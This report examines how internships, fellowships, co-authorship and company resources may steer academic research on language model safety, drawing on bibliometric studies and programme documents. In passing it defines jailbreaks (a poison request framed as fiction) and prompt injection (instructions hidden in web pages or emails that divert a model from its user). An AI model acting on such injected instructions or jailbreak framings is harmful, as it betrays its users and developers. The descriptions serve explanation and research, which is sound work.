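# How internships, affiliations and company resources shape academic research on language model safety

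## What language model safety research is and how companies take part in it

A large language model is a program that learns to write text from a vast body of existing text. Companies sell these models as chatbots, coding tools and agents that carry out tasks for a user. Safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing harm or acting against the intentions of their developers or users. It is done by universities, non-profit organisations, government institutes and company labs, which are the research groups inside firms that build large language models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Many academics in the field write papers with company labs, train in them, rely on their models or hope to join them. This report examines whether those links change which problems academics study, and whether any change favours defences that companies can put into products.

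Researchers disagree about what counts as safety research. Some include bias in models and others treat it as a separate subject, so a count of "safety papers" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

### The main kinds of safety work

Alignment training makes a model behave as its developers intend. In one common method, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they preferred. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer one of these requests anyway, such as a request for a poison recipe presented as a scene in a novel. Looking for jailbreaks is one form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)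 warns that finding no weaknesses does not show that the risk is low, particularly where the testers had limited access or resources.

The attacker in a jailbreak is normally the user, whereas in a prompt injection a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from what its user asked. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded falling success rates for these attacks as training methods improved.

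Interpretability researchers study the numerical activity inside a model to find out how it arrives at an answer. Post-deployment researchers study what AI systems do once people and businesses use them. They might examine whether a hiring tool treats some applicants worse than others, or how months of conversation with a chatbot affect a lonely user.

These kinds of research need different kinds of access. Finding a jailbreak can take only an ordinary account and some ingenuity. Much interpretability work needs a model's internal numbers, called weights. Anyone can download these for openly released models, but developers seldom share them for their strongest commercial models. Post-deployment research often needs records of user activity, which the company holds.

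### What companies have that universities usually lack

Companies develop most notable AI models. Of the 95 models that the research organisation Epoch AI included in its hand-picked list for 2025, 87 came from industry alone and one from academia, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Developers keep some models unreleased and share them only with selected partners. A university group can do good work on a company's model, but the company sets the terms of access. Outside testers mostly use a public interface or get brief access before launch, rarely more than a few weeks ahead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that they rarely if ever see training data or a model's internals.

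Academic researchers typically have less computing power than companies. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A group with these resources can study smaller models, efficient methods or applications, but *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that it may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about a leading system.

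A company that runs a chatbot also collects a record of what people ask it and how it responds. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with experts on AI safety and ethics, describes this deployment data as one of industry's great strengths, along with its research talent. Several interviewees nonetheless doubted the rigour and neutrality of companies' research. Companies can also pay more than universities for people who could do this research in either place, and doctoral students are aware of this.

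### How industry came to lead

The imbalance is fairly recent. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced it in a 2023 article in *Science*. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, lists the three inputs they followed: computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006. In image classification, the average industry model in 2021 had 29 times as many parameters (the values a model learns during training) as the average academic one.

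Industry's share of AI research output also grew. It produced 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Papers with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% of presentations at leading AI conferences in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

The three authors worried that AI lacks the division of labour found in other fields, where universities do most of the basic research and firms apply it. In AI the same model is often both a commercial product and at the forefront of basic research, so a firm that dominates the applied side also gains power over the direction of basic research. Ahmed told Eastwood in *Study*, an article for MIT's business school, that postdoctoral researchers are more likely to follow industry's lead if the tests they use to measure progress come from industry.

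The article's data cover AI in general, without separating out safety research, and stop before much of the growth in safety papers at AI conferences. Where new PhDs take jobs has also changed a little since then. In 2024, 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and 31.59% in academia, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

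### The kinds of tie

A tie is any link between an academic and a company: shared authorship, a placement, a second post, a grant, computing credits or special access to models. One person can form several ties in a few years. Ines, an invented doctoral student, will serve as an example.

Ines begins with interpretability, working on an openly released model on her university's machines, and has no tie to any company. In her second year she wants to compare her results with a commercial model, so she applies to its developer for free credits. Many such schemes exist. *After the Award* (2026) lists, among others, Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program and a Stanford scheme that gives out Google Cloud credits as grants. Credits cover the use of a product that anyone could pay for, whereas special access provides something that money alone does not, such as an unreleased model or a version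 without its usual refusals.

Ines's university supervisor then wins a grant from the same company, and the grant pays part of her stipend. The company chose to fund the proposal, but Ines may never meet anyone who works there. In the summer she takes a placement there, which is a temporary research position, such as an internship, fellowship or residency, in which the host supplies a supervisor and resources. Her supervisor at the company suggests a project on prompt injection, and they publish it together, so she now also has shared authorship. That could have happened without the placement if a company researcher had written to her with an idea. Her university supervisor later takes a second post, working one day a week at the company lab while keeping his chair. From then on his papers may carry both affiliations, even when the company played no part in them.

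Some of these ties are much easier to see in a paper than others. The joint paper and the double affiliation are visible on the first page. The grant and the credits appear in the acknowledgements if the authors remember to list them. A placement may show up as an affiliation, as a footnote or not at all. The hope of a job may matter as much as any of these ties, but it doesn't appear in the paper. Ines might have picked her first topic because she thought company labs were hiring for it, years before she had any contact with one.

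### Steering and selection

Suppose that Ines finishes her doctorate with three papers on prompt injection, all written with company employees. The placement, or the prospect of a job, may have drawn her away from interpretability, which she would otherwise have kept studying. This would be steering, where a tie to a company, or the hope of one, leads a researcher to a problem they would not otherwise have chosen. Another possibility is selection, where she had already turned to prompt injection on her own and the company offered her the placement for that reason. A count of publications might look the same in both cases, because company ties and prompt-injection papers would appear together either way.

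To tell them apart, it would help to know what Ines worked on before the tie to the company and, better still, what similar students did after the company turned them down. Timing is useful but inconclusive evidence, because a student may change topic to win a placement.

Blandinières and Pellens (2021), in *Scientist's Industry Engagement and the Research Agenda*, show how hard it is to tell whether industry funding steers professors' choice of topics or goes to professors who already care about practical uses. They analysed a 2011 survey of 1,331 German professors in science, engineering and medicine, of whom 12% worked in mathematics or computer science. When industry supplied ten percentage points more of a professor's external funding, the professor was about four points more likely to rate the potential for knowledge transfer as an important reason for choosing a topic, and 1.7 points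 less likely to choose topics for their contribution to scientific discussion. Either explanation fits these results, and Blandinières and Pellens acknowledge that the second, selection, could inflate their estimates. They tested for this with a statistical method that uses irregularities in the data as a substitute for a natural experiment. The estimates held up, and they concluded that selection was not driving them. That conclusion depends on the method's assumptions, and the result on scientific discussion, which was already the weaker of the two, failed one of the standard tests of those assumptions. The survey also recorded professors' stated reasons for choosing topics, not the topics they went on to study.

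Companies can do great damage by selecting which researchers to fund, even if the money doesn't change those researchers' views. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case from heart medicine. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Morganroth held the same views before drug companies came to him. The companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. Those researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and the quick measure became the norm even among scientists without company money. A large trial later found that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death.

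Holman and Bruner also built a simulation to show that this can happen without anyone changing their mind. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments, one slightly better than the other, and each uses a method with its own small bias. A company pays for extra experiments by researchers whose methods favor the worse treatment. Newcomers learn their methods from established researchers, and the most productive researchers train the most newcomers. The simulated researchers judge the treatments only by the results they see, but the group still settles on the better one less often than it would without the company's money. If everyone starts with the same method, the effect disappears because the company cannot favor some methods over others. Public funding may not fix the problem, because a public funder that rewards productivity also rewards the extra output that company money made possible.

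Their case is about which method prevails, but the same mechanism could affect which topics get studied. If company labs gave placements and computing power only to students already working on prompt injection, those students would publish more, get more of the academic posts and train more students of their own. The field would shift toward prompt injection even if no researcher changed topic. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to technology companies, mostly with examples from social media. In one collaboration with Meta, the academic leads already had ties to the company, and they could recruit only colleagues who had taken part in an earlier Meta project.

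### The argument in five premises

Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Irresponsible AI* that conference sponsorship, hiring and joint posts give large technology companies heavy influence over what AI researchers work on. Applying this argument to language model safety requires five premises.

1. **Ties are common.** How common depends on what one counts, since author lists show some ties and hide others.

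2. **Academics depend on what companies supply, or hope to be hired by them.** Use is not yet dependence. A student who could do the same work on an openly released model can take a company's credits without depending on them.

3. **This changes which problems they choose.** Here the claim is about steering. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) states it for AI research at large: the industry's incentives can affect which questions seem worth pursuing and which answers bring grants and tenure.

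4. **The change favours product-relevant defences**, meaning safety methods that a company could build into something it sells now or soon. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a related skew in companies' own research, towards alignment and testing before release and away from problems such as bias in deployed models, and puts it down to the profit motive. The premise goes further, because it concerns academics.

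5. **Other important problems lose work as a result.** For this to hold, researchers must have left those problems or never taken them up. If company money brings extra people into the field, work on product defences can grow while everything else stays the same size.

Some of the premises could be true even if others are false. Selection could produce the outcome in the fifth premise even if the third is false. This would happen if researchers on neglected problems kept their topics but lost posts and students to researchers whom companies had backed. Steering could also occur but do little harm, if the problem Ines gave up mattered less than the one she took on.

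## Affiliation and co-authorship in safety papers

How common company ties are in safety research depends partly on how one counts them. Suppose Ines writes a paper with her university supervisor, a fellow student and one researcher from a company lab, and the supervisor leads the project. An any-affiliation count credits an organisation with every paper with at least one of its people as an author, so the company gets one paper. A primary-organisation count credits only the organisation that led the work, so the company gets none. A fractional count divides the paper equally among its four authors, so the company gets 0.25.

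The any-affiliation count suits the first premise best, because one company co-author is enough to make a tie. But it counts Ines's paper the same as one that three company employees wrote with a student. The primary-organisation count is a better guide to who was in charge, although a company researcher may have suggested the topic of a paper that a professor led. The fractional count estimates a company's share of the work, but it assumes that every author did the same amount, which is unlikely.

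### Safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, except those from NeurIPS 2026, which came too late to include. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026. Most of that growth came after 2023, when the share was 1.5%.

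The compilers then searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for ties to organisations. They compared each paper's first page and acknowledgements with a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and picked the organisation that seemed to have led the work as the primary one. A company could be the primary organisation only if its own authors led the paper, so one Google DeepMind researcher among several university authors was not enough.

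Google DeepMind led 42 papers by this rule, which put it third behind MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers (48 papers), and Mila, an academic institute in Montreal (46). When papers are counted by any author's affiliation, Google DeepMind appeared on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Somebody else led 65 of Google DeepMind's 107 papers, about three in five. Anyone studying ties between companies and academics would want to look at those 65 first, but the primary-organisation count leaves them out of Google DeepMind's total.

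The primary-organisation ranking also favours non-companies, because the model applied a stricter test to companies. It credited fellowship programmes even when they appeared only in the acknowledgements, and it credited Mila with some papers that Mila's members had only co-authored or mentored.

Even counting every paper with any author affiliated with Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, the three labs together had authors on at most about a tenth of the safety papers at these conferences. Their separate counts add up to 232, and the number of distinct papers is lower if some had authors from more than one lab. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which would raise that maximum only slightly.

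Recent papers are also less likely to have a tie to anything on the list. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to a listed organisation or funder, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the compilers could retrieve. The compilers conclude that most of the field's growth is coming from researchers outside the established safety organisations. That may well be right, but the list was drawn up with safety organisations in mind, and the other 804 papers may have ties to companies that are not on it. If Ines had done her placement at a phone maker missing from the list, the resulting paper would be among the 804. So would a paper she wrote at her university a year after a placement at Anthropic, if she didn't mention the placement.

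The safety literature includes preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts as well as conference papers. The material outside conferences matters especially for companies, because some publish heavily on their own websites. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected Anthropic's papers from the company's site because OpenAlex, the public database that supplied most of their data, contained none of them.

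The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition of safety. It includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness to noisy data, explanations of a system's decisions, unwanted bias, and cooperation between people and machines. ETO normally leaves out most work on privacy and purely theoretical arguments about fairness. The definition also covers systems other than language models, so a paper on how self-driving cars perform in fog could qualify.

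ETO's staff labelled sample articles by hand and then built a classifier to imitate their judgements. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. The conference classification includes only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, just under 1% of those accepted. The two counts plainly define safety differently, but they also cover different literatures, so the definitions explain only part of the gap.

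Under ETO's definition, the largest producers were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Carnegie Mellon ranked first among highly cited articles. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, ranked Google first among highly cited articles and listed Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the largest producers overall. Companies and universities are both near the top in each edition, but the exact order doesn't seem stable enough to support an argument.

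### How much the choice of companies matters

Research on language processing, the wider field that includes language models, gives some idea of how many ties a fixed list of companies can miss. Two studies of the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, counted papers with at least one company author and got very different results for the same year.

Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, searched 78,187 papers for authors from the 100 largest technology companies on a stock-exchange list. The share of papers with such an author rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. They used an existing list so that they could not be accused of picking companies to suit their argument, but it left out OpenAI, which was not publicly traded. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, searched 58,687 papers for brand names and general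 signs of a business, such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". They found that 36% of papers in 2022 and more than a third in 2024 had a company author.

The two studies used the same counting rule, so that cannot explain why one figure is more than twice the other. Small and unlisted companies probably account for much of the difference. Some of it may come from the data, since Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that their software missed some affiliations, whereas Bosten and Kleinberg dropped papers with missing or garbled ones. The more inclusive figure looks closer to the truth. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) checked 100 papers from one leading 2022 conference by hand and found a company affiliation on 44%.

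16% is therefore a poor estimate of how many safety papers have a tie to some company. But we can't correct the safety figures by multiplying them by two and a half, because the conference classification also counts non-profits and funders, and safety papers may have fewer commercial co-authors than machine translation papers do.

Bosten and Kleinberg's data also show that companies rarely publish alone in language research. Of the 16,226 papers with a company author, only 1,574 had no author from outside industry. About nine in ten were joint work with a university, research institute or non-profit.

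In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) extracted affiliations from 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023, and found that 1,919 (9%) had both company and academic authors. The most frequent company partners were Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba, and eight of the ten most frequent academic partners were Chinese. A list built around well-known American and British safety labs would miss many of these collaborations.

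They also found that the share of joint papers peaked around 2020 and then fell. For most of the period, about 80% of joint papers had an academic as first author, the person who usually does most of the writing. Counting papers by primary organisation would presumably assign most of those papers to universities.

Yamauchi and Katsurai also asked whether joint papers differ in content. They trained a language model to tell the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers with no company author. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right about half the time, the model was right about 61% of the time, and they concluded that the content was not very different. This is mild evidence against a strong company influence on topics in AI at large, but it is little evidence about safety research. The test covered every subject at two big conferences and could easily miss a shift from interpretability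 to prompt injection within one small field. The comparison will also understate company influence if academics choose topics in the hope of being hired, because papers without company authors will reflect that too.

### The people who connect companies and universities

*What holds AI safety together?* maps co-authorship on 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Anna Thieser and a co-author, both doctoral students in social science, used the map to look for the people who bring university and company researchers together, which paper counts do not show.

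The co-authorship map links every pair of authors who shared a paper, with weaker links for papers with more authors. For a paper with *n* authors, each pair's link has a strength of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 1 for a two-author paper and 0.5 for a five-author paper. Without an adjustment like this, a single company report with a hundred authors could dominate the map.

They then calculated each author's betweenness centrality, which measures how often the author lies on the shortest chain of co-authors connecting two other people in the network. Someone who writes with two groups that otherwise don't write together scores higher than someone who writes many papers but only with close colleagues.

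Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the 200 papers, but they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most had changed sector in mid-career, rather than publishing as students at a university and then going to work elsewhere. Academics were also over-represented at the top of the ranking.

This result partly reflects how many papers each author has in the collection. An author with only one paper has a betweenness of zero, because all of his or her co-authors are already directly linked to each other, and has little chance of showing two affiliations. Prolific authors will therefore tend to have both higher betweenness and more affiliations, even if changing sector does nothing to connect people. A fairer test would compare authors with several affiliations to others who had written as many papers. The finding may well still hold, but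 60% against 10% exaggerates the contrast.

Universities were again central among institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers of the 200, but they ranked well below elite universities on a measure that gives higher scores to institutions with well-connected partners. Thieser and her co-author describe the company labs as surprisingly insular. They compare the field to a trading zone, where different kinds of institution exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but remain independent.

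Several readers objected to the sample. Thieser and her co-author had chosen the papers by hand to capture what people in the field regard as its canon. They started from landmark papers, followed discussions on X and two online forums, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. One reader thought 200 papers were far too few and pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185. The same reader suggested that universities might look so central because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. Another reader, josh l, argued that drawing the sample from what a few communities treat as canon shapes the conclusions. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200, and even a strict filter would leave far more papers than the map includes.

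In reply to the first objection, the two students conceded that a fellow might give only a graduate programme as an affiliation, which would make work done close to industry appear as university work. They said they would check how often this happened, and they planned to repeat the analysis on a larger and less selective set of papers. They had avoided choosing papers by keyword because they feared it would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. Thieser answered the complaint about the canon by saying that every purposive sample is opinionated, and asked for names that would balance theirs. She and her co-author had considered using citations, but a citation can mean many things, and they were more interested in who works together than in who has influence.

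Landmark papers are reasonable to study, but they are a risky basis for claims about how common company ties are, because they come disproportionately from famous institutions. Judging by the conference figures, most recent safety authors seem to have no link to those institutions.

A larger study with explicit selection rules also found that a few people account for most of the links between two groups, in this case safety researchers and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences. They found that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. Roytburg and Miller removed authors with a single paper before they mapped the network, which left 4,564 of 20,690 people. They did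 not separate companies from universities, so their study supports the general pattern but not the claim about people who change sector.

### Why some studies find little co-authorship

Strauss and colleagues compared safety research at five AI companies and six American universities and reported "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups, but gave no figure. This seems to conflict with the 107 papers that had a Google DeepMind author, most of which someone else led, and with the high rate of joint work in language research. The way Strauss and colleagues counted explains most of the apparent conflict.

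The comparison covers eleven institutions, six of which are universities. A paper by Google and Stanford falls in both groups, but a paper by Google and the University of Toronto does not, because Toronto is not one of the six. Google may therefore have many academic co-authors whom the comparison does not count.

The fractional figures suggest that company researchers also write safety papers with people outside industry. Before any adjustment, the companies had 383 safety papers. Counting only each company's share of the authors reduced the total to 255. On average, about a third of the authorship of a company's paper therefore belonged to people outside that company, though some of them will have worked at other companies. The universities' total fell further, from 795 to 438.

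Strauss and colleagues also gave each author only one institution. When an author listed several, the researchers chose one of the eleven if they could, and otherwise the first one listed. Ines's supervisor, who has a university chair and a second post at a company lab, counts as a company author if the lab is one of the five companies and his university is not one of the six. If his university is one of the six and his second employer is a start-up, he counts as an academic and his start-up post is not recorded. Either way, he cannot make a paper joint by himself, though he can in Yamauchi and Katsurai's count, because they looked for at least one academic and one company affiliation anywhere on the paper.

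Interns cause a similar problem. Suppose Ines lists only the company as her affiliation on the paper from her placement, and her co-authors are two company employees. This is a pure company paper in every count that relies on affiliations, although a doctoral student wrote it. If she lists only her university, the same work counts as a joint paper.

| Study | An intern | Someone with two posts |
|---|---|---|
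| 2026 conference classification | Company counts if it is on the list and the first page names it; fellowships also count from the acknowledgements | Any-affiliation count can credit both employers, if both are on the list |
| Abdalla and colleagues, paper count | Company counts only if the paper gives it as an affiliation | One listed company affiliation makes it a company paper |
| Abdalla and colleagues, CV study | Separate entry for internships | Separate code that names both employers |
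| Yamauchi and Katsurai | Depends on the affiliations the paper gives | Makes the paper joint, even without other company authors |
| *What holds AI safety together?* | Depends on the affiliations the paper gives | Counts as a person with several affiliations |
| Strauss and colleagues | One institution only, from the eleven if possible | One institution only, from the eleven if possible |

Whether co-authorship between academics and companies counts as low can depend on the level expected. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found that between 15% and 25% in a typical month had both academic and company authors. They compared this with the share expected if authors teamed up at random. If a fraction *p* of all authors work for companies and the rest are academics, the chance that a team of *k* people includes both is 1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>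 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For example, if 30% of authors work for companies, a random team of five has an 83% chance of being mixed. If the actual share of mixed papers is 20%, that is about a quarter of the random level.

Their monthly results were mostly between 0.23 and 0.37 of the random level. They could not classify many of the preprints. When they estimated the missing affiliations from hand-checked samples, the range rose to 0.33–0.47. They conclude that something is holding collaboration back, and suggest that companies' greater computing power may be part of the reason.

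Random mixing is a very demanding standard, though, because people write with nearby colleagues and their own students. Two universities in the same city would probably fail to meet it too. In the 200-paper network, links between institutions showed almost no preference for partners of the same type, with a score of 0.087 on a scale where zero means no preference. This suggests that safety researchers crossed between sectors fairly readily when they worked with people outside their own institution. A fifth of the field's papers are joint, which is plenty of contact between companies and academics, even if random mixing would produce four times as many.

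### Ties that appear on a CV but not on a paper

Affiliations show where authors said they worked when they wrote a paper. Abdalla and colleagues searched CVs and personal websites to find earlier ties. They picked one author at random from each paper at ACL 2022, the main conference on language processing, which left 681 people after withdrawals. They recorded each person's current and past jobs, internships, and grants or awards from companies.

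Of the authors analysed, 30% had a current company affiliation. Past ties were far more common. Among students whose information was available online, 74% had done a company internship or won a company scholarship. The figure was 81% in the United States, 75% in China and 65% in Europe. Among academic staff, 66% had received company funding at some point. The figure was 72% in the United States and 38% in Europe, a much wider gap than among students.

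These figures are rough. Many authors had no full CV online, and those who did may have had more or fewer company ties than average. When another researcher repeated the coding for 20 authors, the two agreed on whether a person had done an internship in only 71% of cases. They disagreed mostly because one had found information that the other had missed. The student figure also combines internships with scholarships, which may involve no contact with a company's researchers. The sample comes from a single conference on language processing in 2022, before the surge in safety papers.

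Even so, the gap between the two halves of the study is too wide for coding errors to explain. Only 14% of that year's language papers had an author from one of the 100 companies, but about three-quarters of the students at the field's main conference had received money from a company or worked for one. If safety students resemble them, the first premise is much better supported for people than for papers, and many safety papers that look purely academic have authors who had spent a summer at a company.

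## Internships, fellowships and hiring

Ines was an interpretability researcher when she started her placement, but the paper she wrote there was on prompt injection. A series of ordinary decisions could have changed her topic without anyone ordering her to change it, and the host made most of those decisions before she arrived.

### How a placement can settle a topic

Companies begin to influence research when they advertise fellowships. Anthropic runs a fellows programme that pays outsiders to do safety research under its staff, and it asks them to work on some of its highest-priority questions. The advertised areas include interpretability, robustness against deliberate attacks, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers give a fault on purpose so that they can study it. Someone who wants to study how hiring software treats applicants will not find that subject listed, and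 can either apply elsewhere or change subject.

The next step is matching applicants with supervisors. MATS asks applicants to rank its research streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. The mentors rank the applicants, and the programme uses both rankings to decide on offers. In MATS's Anthropic stream, mentors pitch projects at an opening session, and fellows have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker at its milestones. Ines would have a real choice, but mostly among projects that other people had proposed.

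The host's data and models can narrow the choice further. An intern who works on the safety of a company's live product needs access to that product, and she loses that access when she returns to her university. Fellowships for outsiders are less restrictive in this respect. Anthropic's fellows mainly use openly released models and public interfaces, so they can continue a project after they leave.

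Most placements last between three and six months. MATS plans its empirical projects to produce something concrete by the end, such as a paper or a set of tests, and one mentor there divides the twelve weeks into "fast-paced research sprints" with regular deadlines. Researchers can get a measurable result from work on a jailbreak or a defence against one in that time, but they can't complete a study of how a year of conversation with a chatbot affects lonely people, even if the host cares about the question.

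If the company approves publication, Ines leaves with a paper, working code and the beginnings of a reputation in prompt injection. A second paper on the subject will take her less effort than a return to interpretability. The company has also had months to watch her work. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, asked its company members about doctoral internships in all fields. *Industry Internships for Ph.D. Candidates* reports that those that had hosted interns named the chance to assess them for later jobs as the top benefit. Anthropic is open about the same purpose and said in its advertisement for the 2026 fellowships that it was looking for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic".

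The programmes' own documents establish most of these steps, but they do not show that any student would otherwise have worked on something else.

### Who runs the placement

In a company internship, the student works inside the firm. In its listing for *Research Scientist Intern, GenAI Red Team (PhD)*, Meta invites doctoral students to improve the safety and robustness of deployed systems, publish their results and "contribute to research that can be applied to Meta product development". That phrase directly links the research to products, but it also appears in Meta's listing for *Research Scientist Intern, AI Alignment*, so it may be standard wording and weak evidence of how supervisors pick individual projects. Meta offered between $7,650 and $12,134 a month, plus equity, for the alignment internship in October 2025. Firms better known for other products also take safety interns. For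 its *Research Intern, Quality & Safety* position, Zoom sought doctoral students for 2026 to develop practical ways of making its AI trustworthy.

Company-run fellowships bring in outsiders to do research meant for publication. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time. According to the early-2026 advertisement, over 80% of fellows in the cohorts up to then had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. The drop may mean little, because the newer hiring figure is based on people who joined rather than on offers, and recent fellows have had less time to publish.

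Some fellows' work has gone straight into products. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreak after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic describes this as a key component of the safeguards on its released models. Other fellows' work has no obvious product use. One group found that a model can pass on a trait, such as a preference for owls, to another model through lists of numbers unrelated to owls. Another released tools that let outside researchers trace how an open model arrives at its answers. The programme has since expanded beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and system performance for January 2027, so future counts of Anthropic fellows will include people who don't work on safety.

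In September, OpenAI started a similar pilot called the OpenAI Safety Fellowship (OpenAI, 2026). Its priority areas include evaluation, ethics, privacy, severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and must produce a substantial output, such as a paper or dataset, but get no access to the company's internal systems.

MATS is an independent non-profit, although many of its mentors work for company labs. Its latest summer round had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS names mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from non-profits such as Redwood Research. An earlier MATS announcement also listed Britain's AI Security Institute and the think tank RAND. A fellow can therefore spend twelve weeks on a company researcher's idea without being employed by the company. Fellows can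 also put pressure on companies. For example, one mentor wants them to hack AI systems already in use, to force the makers to invest in fixing the underlying weaknesses.

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. It does not separate company jobs from others, so this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 35%.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing budget | Who proposes the project |
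|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta red-team internship | 12–24 weeks | $7,800–$11,293 a month | Not advertised | Not advertised |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week (early 2026) | About $15,000 a month | Anthropic mentors pitch; fellows choose and help shape |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | About 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount not announced | Credits for OpenAI's models and other computing support | OpenAI sets priority areas |
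| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks | Usually the mentor; some accept fellows' ideas |

Unlike all of these, a professor's part-time company post need not end. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019), which drew on conversations about American computing departments, reported that professors were spending more of their week at companies than before, sometimes with no time limit on the arrangement. Even those who kept to the customary one day in five were signing employee contracts with non-disclosure and non-compete terms. The report predates the chatbot boom and does not count such posts in safety research. A professor's choice of topic can influence more research than an intern's, because professors also suggest topics to their students. If Ines's supervisor turns to prompt injection after taking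 his company post, a first-year student in his group may do the same without meeting anyone from the company.

### What a published paper does for a career

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence on hiring. The three economists used online professional profiles to trace the education and job histories of about 150,000 people who had published computer science conference papers between 2000 and 2023. Their "top firms" are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Of the researchers who finished a PhD in 2005, 5% worked at one of these firms three years later and 26% were on the tenure track, the usual route to a permanent academic post. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 11% and 15%.

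The economists used ICLR to test whether a publication itself helps someone get a job at a top firm. ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning marginal acceptance. Editors accepted more than 80% of papers with an average above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. Between those averages, the decision could depend heavily on which editor handled the paper. Two authors with equally good work might therefore get different decisions, so the economists could compare their later careers.

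The study covers about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. For the main analysis, the economists kept only those who were not at a top firm the year before. They then subtracted the change in rejected authors' employment at top firms from the change for accepted authors.

Accepted authors had better papers on average and somewhat different careers, so comparing them directly with rejected authors would be misleading. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave each rejected author a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of acceptance predicted from the reviewers' scores and the author's background, including past jobs and publications. A rejected author with a 75% chance of acceptance has a weight of three, and one with a 20% chance has a weight of one quarter. The weighted group of rejected authors then resembles the accepted group.

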